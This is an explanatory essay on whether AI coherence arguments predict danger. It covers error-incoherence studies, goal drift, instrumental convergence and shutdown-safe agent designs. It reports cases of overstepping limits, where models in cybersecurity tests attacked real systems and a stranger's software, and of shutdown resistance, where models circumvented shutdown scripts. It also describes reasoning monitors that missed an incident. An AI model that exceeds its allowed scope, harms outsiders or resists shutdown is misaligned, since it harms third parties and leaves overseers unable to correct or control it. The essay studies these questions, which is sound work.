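Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), the MMLU exam, and multiple-choice questions about AI risk. In SWE-bench, agents had to fix bugs in real software, and unit tests checked the fixes.

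Across these tasks, errors were more incoherent on the questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question and SWE-bench task into longer and shorter halves. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, even though the two halves had similar success rates.

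Yet setting models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for all except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be more a symptom of incoherence than a cause of it. An attempt that has gone wrong may run long because the model is stuck, whereas a larger reasoning budget gives the model more room to catch mistakes in any attempt.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every difficulty group of MMLU questions. With size, the remaining errors became less incoherent on easy questions but stayed about as incoherent or became more so on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

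A toy experiment gave a clearer result. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, then let each network take many steps on its own. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep up a long series of consistent steps.

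Averaging several answers to the same question also helps, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stays the same. But an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again, so its mistakes may accumulate. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

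### A large share of a small error

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the measure doesn't support this forecast. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it almost never makes errors. A rock would count as extremely coherent, as would a broken model that gives the same answer to every question.

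The coding test shows how far this can go. If a repair fails a unit test in a fraction $p$ of attempts, and each failure counts as an error of 1, then

$$\text{Bias}^2 = p^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{Incoherence} = 1-p$$

A model that fails the test half the time is 50% incoherent on it. If it improves until it fails only 10% of the time, its incoherence rises to 90%, whatever causes the failures, so better models can look less coherent. This effect doesn't obviously explain the result for longer attempts, because those succeeded about as often as shorter ones.

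The same post criticizes the study for basically assuming away deceptive schemers, systems that hide their real goals. Such a system would have good reason to answer exam questions correctly, so its mistakes would reveal little about its goals. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They believe the objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted, and they worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models become more capable.

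Error-incoherence also doesn't measure whether a system satisfies the axioms. The letting agency's program that always picks flat A over B, B over C and C over A violates the axioms because its preferences are circular, yet its choices have no variance. An expected utility maximizer that is indifferent between two wrong answers may pick either at random, which produces variance without violating any axiom. So the study is evidence about whether advanced systems will keep pursuing the same result, but not about whether they will satisfy the axioms.

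### When the goal holds and the beliefs give way

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original objective. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) measured it by giving agents a goal in their instructions and then exposing them to competing objectives. Every model drifted to some degree. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), even in the hardest setting.

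By 2026 agents were working on single tasks for much longer, and some evidence about their persistence comes from accidents. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In all of them the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond it.

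These runs show that a model can hold to an assigned task for many hours, and that this persistence can be what makes it dangerous. We can't use them to estimate how often agents stay on course, because Anthropic found the runs by searching an enormous number of transcripts for harm. Anthropic identified two faults: the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

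Claude Mythos 5, a model released in June 2026, was the worst case. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic then reran the model from points in the original transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous.

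Other models responded to different cues. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead far less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized that its surroundings were real, but that may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

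### Judging an action harmful and doing it anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 exceeded a test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it attempted an attack involving a software maintainer unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

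If the model attacked only because it believed the maintainer was a simulated character, correcting that belief should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation. They took the model's own summary of its work just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let some copies of the model continue the task and asked others directly about the situation.

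After about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as harmful and outside the scope of the test. Copies that continued the task still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed some gap of this kind between judgment and conduct, but its size depended on what the researchers asked. Only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap when the question was just whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person.

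Mythos 5's stated reasons also shifted in a consistent direction. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered plainly invalid, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. One was that the test must be solvable, so its designers must have meant this route to work. The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, so its stated beliefs changed to fit a goal that stayed the same. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

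None of this has to violate an axiom. A system that values finishing its task far more than avoiding harm could truthfully say that an attack would hurt someone and then carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues raise another possibility for Mythos 5, that direct questions and long tasks draw on different habits, and that training in good conduct has shaped the habits used for questions much more than those used for long tasks. This fits Lindsey's (2026) report, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

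These results come from cybersecurity tasks, and the reruns took place in simulations that models sometimes recognized as simulations. But in a further evaluation with 100 invented scenarios, six of eight models at least sometimes tried to deliver an attack to someone outside the exercise. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5 and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, although GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it saw were fabricated. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm in its written reasoning. Anthropic's later models attacked much less often, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the models' behavior had improved.

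### Inconsistent systems can still do harm

Hägele and colleagues' measure would make the July incident look reassuring, even though the model may have pursued its task single-mindedly within each harmful run. If a run counts as an error when the model went beyond the scope of the test, nine of the 43 runs were errors, and the formula for unit tests gives an incoherence of 34/43, or 79%. Most of the error is therefore variance, which suggests an accident-prone system with no stable aim. But the score compares runs with one another and doesn't measure how consistently the model acts within a run. It rises as harmful runs become rarer, however determined the model is during them.

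Harm can also be harder to prevent when a model's statements don't match its actions. A developer who asked Mythos 5 about the attack would often have got the answer that the attack was wrong. Reading the model's reasoning during the task might not have helped either. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, and found that these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in Anthropic's own tests, because the monitor concluded from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

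## Does the case for danger from AI depend on coherence?

AI can do some kinds of harm without being coherent. Mythos 5 tried to attack a stranger's software project, though nobody had shown that its preferences satisfied the four axioms. But people have used the coherence argument to support a much broader forecast that almost any advanced system will gather resources and resist shutdown, which will bring it into conflict with people. Even if a system maximizes expected utility, that forecast requires further premises, mostly about the system's preferences.

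### One greenhouse, three goals

Suppose an AI that runs a greenhouse always maximizes expected utility, and its utility depends only on whether its current action follows the watering manual. Nothing that happens later affects that utility, so the AI has no reason to prevent people from switching it off.

Suppose instead that the maximizer wants 500 kg of tomatoes from this greenhouse by September. A shutdown in June would ruin the harvest, so it has a reason to prevent one, but it has much less reason to gather resources. Say it has a 95% chance of reaching its target, and a neighbour's water pump would raise this to 97%. If trying to take the pump carries a 3% risk of permanent shutdown, the attempt would lower its overall chance to 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, so it should leave the pump alone. It would still take the pump if doing so had no risk or other downside, because a maximizer with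 a modest goal still has some reason to make success more certain.

Now suppose it wants as many tomatoes as possible, everywhere and forever. More land and electricity will always help, and people want both for other purposes.

The AI maximizes expected utility in all three cases. To predict conflict, we also have to assume that it has goals about future states of the world, that these goals are broad enough for extra resources to keep helping, that they clash with human aims, and that the AI is capable enough to act on them. None of these assumptions follows from the axioms. Shah (2018) points out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* assumes goals from the start, because it defines an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world.

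### What the critics conclude

Since any behaviour fits some utility function, Shah concludes that coherence alone implies neither goals nor danger. He also questions the warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. For example, a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others might mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, and this small error would not lead to catastrophe.

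In a later comment, Shah suggested imagining a world without chance, where an AI can predict exactly what each action will lead to. An AI with the wrong goals would be just as dangerous there. But it would have no lotteries to rank, so the axioms would require little more than transitivity, which means that an AI that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It is hard to believe that we could infer a takeover from that. Shah doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he bases this on facts about people and how they build AI.

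Ngo's objection that the axioms permit preferences over whole histories also means that anyone predicting danger must first say what the agent cares about. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further and deny that rational agents must comply with expected utility theory. They add that the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, and they propose designing AI systems to follow norms suited to their social roles, such as assistant.

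### Grace's force toward goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that Shah had shown only what is logically possible, while a forecaster needs to know what is likely. She also argued that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer can't show that it is coherent just by inventing a utility function that fits its behaviour.

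In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a more restricted membership than the original. The program's goal might have been exactly this sequence of deals. But if its goals are a good membership and a low price, and it weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. Grace thinks this creates an incentive for change, which could come from the program itself, its makers or competition from more coherent programs.

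She expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed. A system that is indifferent about buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a price such as twelve, and is much less likely to come to value the exact sequence of trades it has been making. Once it has settled on a price, it stops undoing its own work and achieves more, as a company does when it stops replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans.

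Grace doesn't estimate how strong this force is, and notes that humans still show Allais's pattern after hundreds of thousands of years. In a footnote, she says it's unclear whether an incoherent creature should want to reform. This is a difficulty for systems with circular preferences, because every possible repair would conflict with at least one of those preferences.

In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah accepted that the argument applies to agents that already care about fairly simple things. He had objected to an earlier step, the inference from "this system is intelligent" to "this system cares about something". Grace agreed that the force probably doesn't act on systems with no goals, and that its strength elsewhere is unknown. In a summary published two weeks later, AI Impacts claimed only that systems that are already slightly goal-directed face some pressure towards coherence,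 and arguably towards goal-directedness.

Ngo was less satisfied. He said he didn't know what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent maximizer, because Grace had appealed to internal preferences without saying what they are. He compared utility to a video game character's health points. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die from too much damage, but the theorems wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that a sound theory of health points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might, but thought that using utility functions to reason about how to design AI is more like trying to design the liver.

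### Is power useful for almost any goal?

If a system has goals, we may be able to predict some of its behaviour without knowing what they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain subgoals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Several writers have tried to prove versions of this thesis, and their results depend on their assumptions about how goals are distributed.

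Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, study an agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward an optimal agent would collect from there. The discount factor $\gamma$ says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible reward functions.

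Suppose a robot in a hallway can enter any one of three rooms, where it then stays forever. Each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The hallway's power is the average of the best of three rewards, which is 0.75. The robot can't leave the off state, so that state's power is the average of a single reward, which is 0.5.

If the robot can choose between the hallway and switching itself off, and barely discounts the future, it should switch off only if being off has a higher reward than any of the three rooms. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and count the ways of reassigning them to states. If the rewards all differ, being off has a higher reward than all three rooms in a quarter of the reassignments, so the robot should stay on in the other three quarters. In a 2021 post, *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*,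 Turner extended this approach to preferences that satisfy the axioms. The tendency to stay on comes from giving every reassignment equal weight, since an agent that likes being off best can be just as coherent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this kind of counting can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can move among but never leave. If Dreamland offers nine permanent dreams and the hallway leads to three rooms, three quarters of the reassignments favour Dreamland. But the robot would probably value all the dreams about equally, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour and doesn't show that designers can make AI safe by adding dreams. As with the fruit trades, the result depends on how finely we describe the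 outcomes.

Thorstad also denies that real agents could easily have had their values reshuffled. On his view, someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved a related theorem that does take training into account. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced optimal behaviour in training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that this ignores generalization, because a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. This is a fair objection to weighting the reward functions equally. But the agent that ran past its coin shows that more than one goal can fit the training, so it doesn't follow that an agent will learn the intended one.

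### Random goals in any decision

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers any decision tree with finitely many steps and represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utility functions, and give zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

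For example, suppose an agent with little computing power can give any one of three outcomes a 60% chance, with the other two equally likely, and that more computing power would raise this to 90%. It values its favourite outcome at 1 and the others at 0. If trying to get the computing power carries a risk $p$ of ending up with an outcome worth 0, the agent should try whenever

$$0.9(1-p) > 0.6$$

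which means whenever the risk is below one third. The same calculation applies whichever of the three outcomes the agent likes best.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that random agents favour can rank every pair of options, so in many situations such notions yield no prediction. They are more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and doubts the argument that exploitation would make it do so. His theorems therefore show only what follows if we grant the coherence argument's conclusion.

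In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, so that how much it likes one possible world is independent of how much it likes the others. He calls the agent biased towards an option if it is more likely to choose that option than it would be if all the available options were equally likely. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. For example, stopping to develop advanced technology would delay an agent that wants only to bring you milk as soon as possible.

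Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival partly because Tarsney treats being dead as roughly equivalent to being alive and doing nothing, while Gallow's agents may care about the difference. Even the bias Gallow finds towards keeping the same desires can be disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. On the other hand, real agents probably value similar worlds similarly, so they could share tendencies that Gallow's method misses by using random agents.

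Even if agents had a strong general tendency to seek power, we wouldn't know how far they would go to get it. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. The case for catastrophe requires agents that want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily obliterate their rivals.

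### Danger without a coherence theorem

In Thorstad's summary, Joe Carlsmith's case for danger has six premises: (1) powerful AI agents will be feasible, (2) there will be strong incentives to build them, (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy, (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people, (5) this will grow until humanity is disempowered, and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. The axioms appear in none of these premises. Writers often defend the fourth by appealing to instrumental convergence, but training could also produce power-seeking directly.

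Developers train AI to pursue goals over long tasks because people will pay for systems that can finish a software project or run a laboratory. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that seeking power often leads to useful results, so training may reward it. Punishing the cases that developers notice could teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching. The paper cites an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to score well in games took the most power-seeking actions. This case for danger doesn't use the coherence argument, and Ngo is one of that argument's main critics.

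Yudkowsky and Soares also rely more on training in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a system trained to succeed at many hard tasks will learn to get past obstacles and so will behave as if it wants things. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the book for relying on vague theoretical arguments and parables instead of evidence.

In a comment on Shah's essay, a defender of the original argument similarly appealed to training, arguing that reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes penalizes strategies that run in circles, so it would eliminate a preference for circular histories. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument, but that it works by giving a reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, and Shah's point was that such a reason is needed.

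Shutdown tests show how task training could lead a model to resist shutdown without any desire to survive. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply, and also when told that a better system would replace them. The models were apparently trying to finish the task and had misjudged which instruction mattered more. All the models are now more than a year old, and nothing serious was at stake in the tests.

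To do harm, a system only has to pursue the wrong aim competently in some situations, and its preferences may be incomplete or circular in all the others. Thorstad doubts that training will produce goals bad enough for catastrophe, partly because language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research on a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But Mythos 5 also gave the right answer when asked about attacking the software maintainer, and copies working on the task attacked anyway. A good answer to a moral question is weak evidence about what a model will do during a long task.

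### Designing an AI that people can switch off

One proposal for keeping advanced AI under control depends on violating completeness. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to influence its off switch whenever it prefers what it expects after a shutdown to what it expects otherwise, or the reverse. An agent with complete preferences lacks such a preference only when it values the two exactly equally, and the slightest improvement to either one creates a preference. An agent with a preferential gap between the two still has no preference after a slight improvement. Thornley therefore wants advanced agents to have the gap that he and his colleagues produced in simple ones, with preferences only between runs of the same length.

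Suppose an agent earns money for its user. There is an even chance that someone will shut it down tonight, after it has earned £10. Otherwise it will run all week and earn £100. It can pay £5 to disable the off switch, which guarantees the full week. An ordinary maximizer of the user's money disables the switch, because £95 is more than the average of £55 it would get otherwise. With some additional conditions, Thornley's agent treats the chance of each length as fixed. For this agent, disabling the switch counts as an even chance of £5 or £95, which averages £50, so it leaves the switch alone. This protection doesn't depend on the agent having good goals, since an agent that wanted paperclips would make the same calculation in paperclips.

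Thorstad objects that such agents would perform worse. If running out of battery counts as a shutdown, the same reasoning would stop the agent from paying £5 for a charge that let it work all week. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds and got near-optimal results by their own measures. But their measure of usefulness compares each run with the best possible run of the same length. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, an agent that chooses each length half the time averages 5.5 coins and an ordinary agent gets ten, yet both receive a perfect score for usefulness.

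Thorstad suggests that an agent with complete preferences may accept shutdown if it cares about what people want. For example, a plan might be worth 10 if it is harmless and −100 if it is harmful, while shutting down is worth 0. With a 1% chance of harm, the plan has an expected utility of 8.9. If a person's urgent request to stop raises that chance to 20%, the expected utility falls to −12 and the agent should stop. So expected utility maximization doesn't imply resistance to shutdown. But the agent has to share enough of our concerns, and Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where developers have failed to make it share them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats shutdown as part of a game in which the AI tries to satisfy a human's preferences. Every action comes with an instruction to shut down or carry on, and the human's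 preferences about shutdown must be independent of those about the work.

Another objection is that an agent that doesn't resist its own shutdown could build other agents that do. Thornley replies that the easiest agents for it to make are copies of itself, which would have the same gaps in their preferences, and that it wouldn't put extra effort into secretly building different ones. A further objection is that the agent might act against people who are in the way of its work, whether or not they could switch it off. Thornley expects it to do this openly if secrecy takes more effort, which would give people a chance to shut it down.

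If the coherence argument were right about completeness, capable agents would tend to fill these gaps, and the safeguard would weaken. Petersen's limit on how many gaps an agent's own choices can fill is somewhat reassuring, because the agent never compares runs of different lengths. But the limit doesn't cover some problems involving chance, or gaps that developers fill through training. A company that rewarded its agents for total coins collected would be training them to prefer the longer run.
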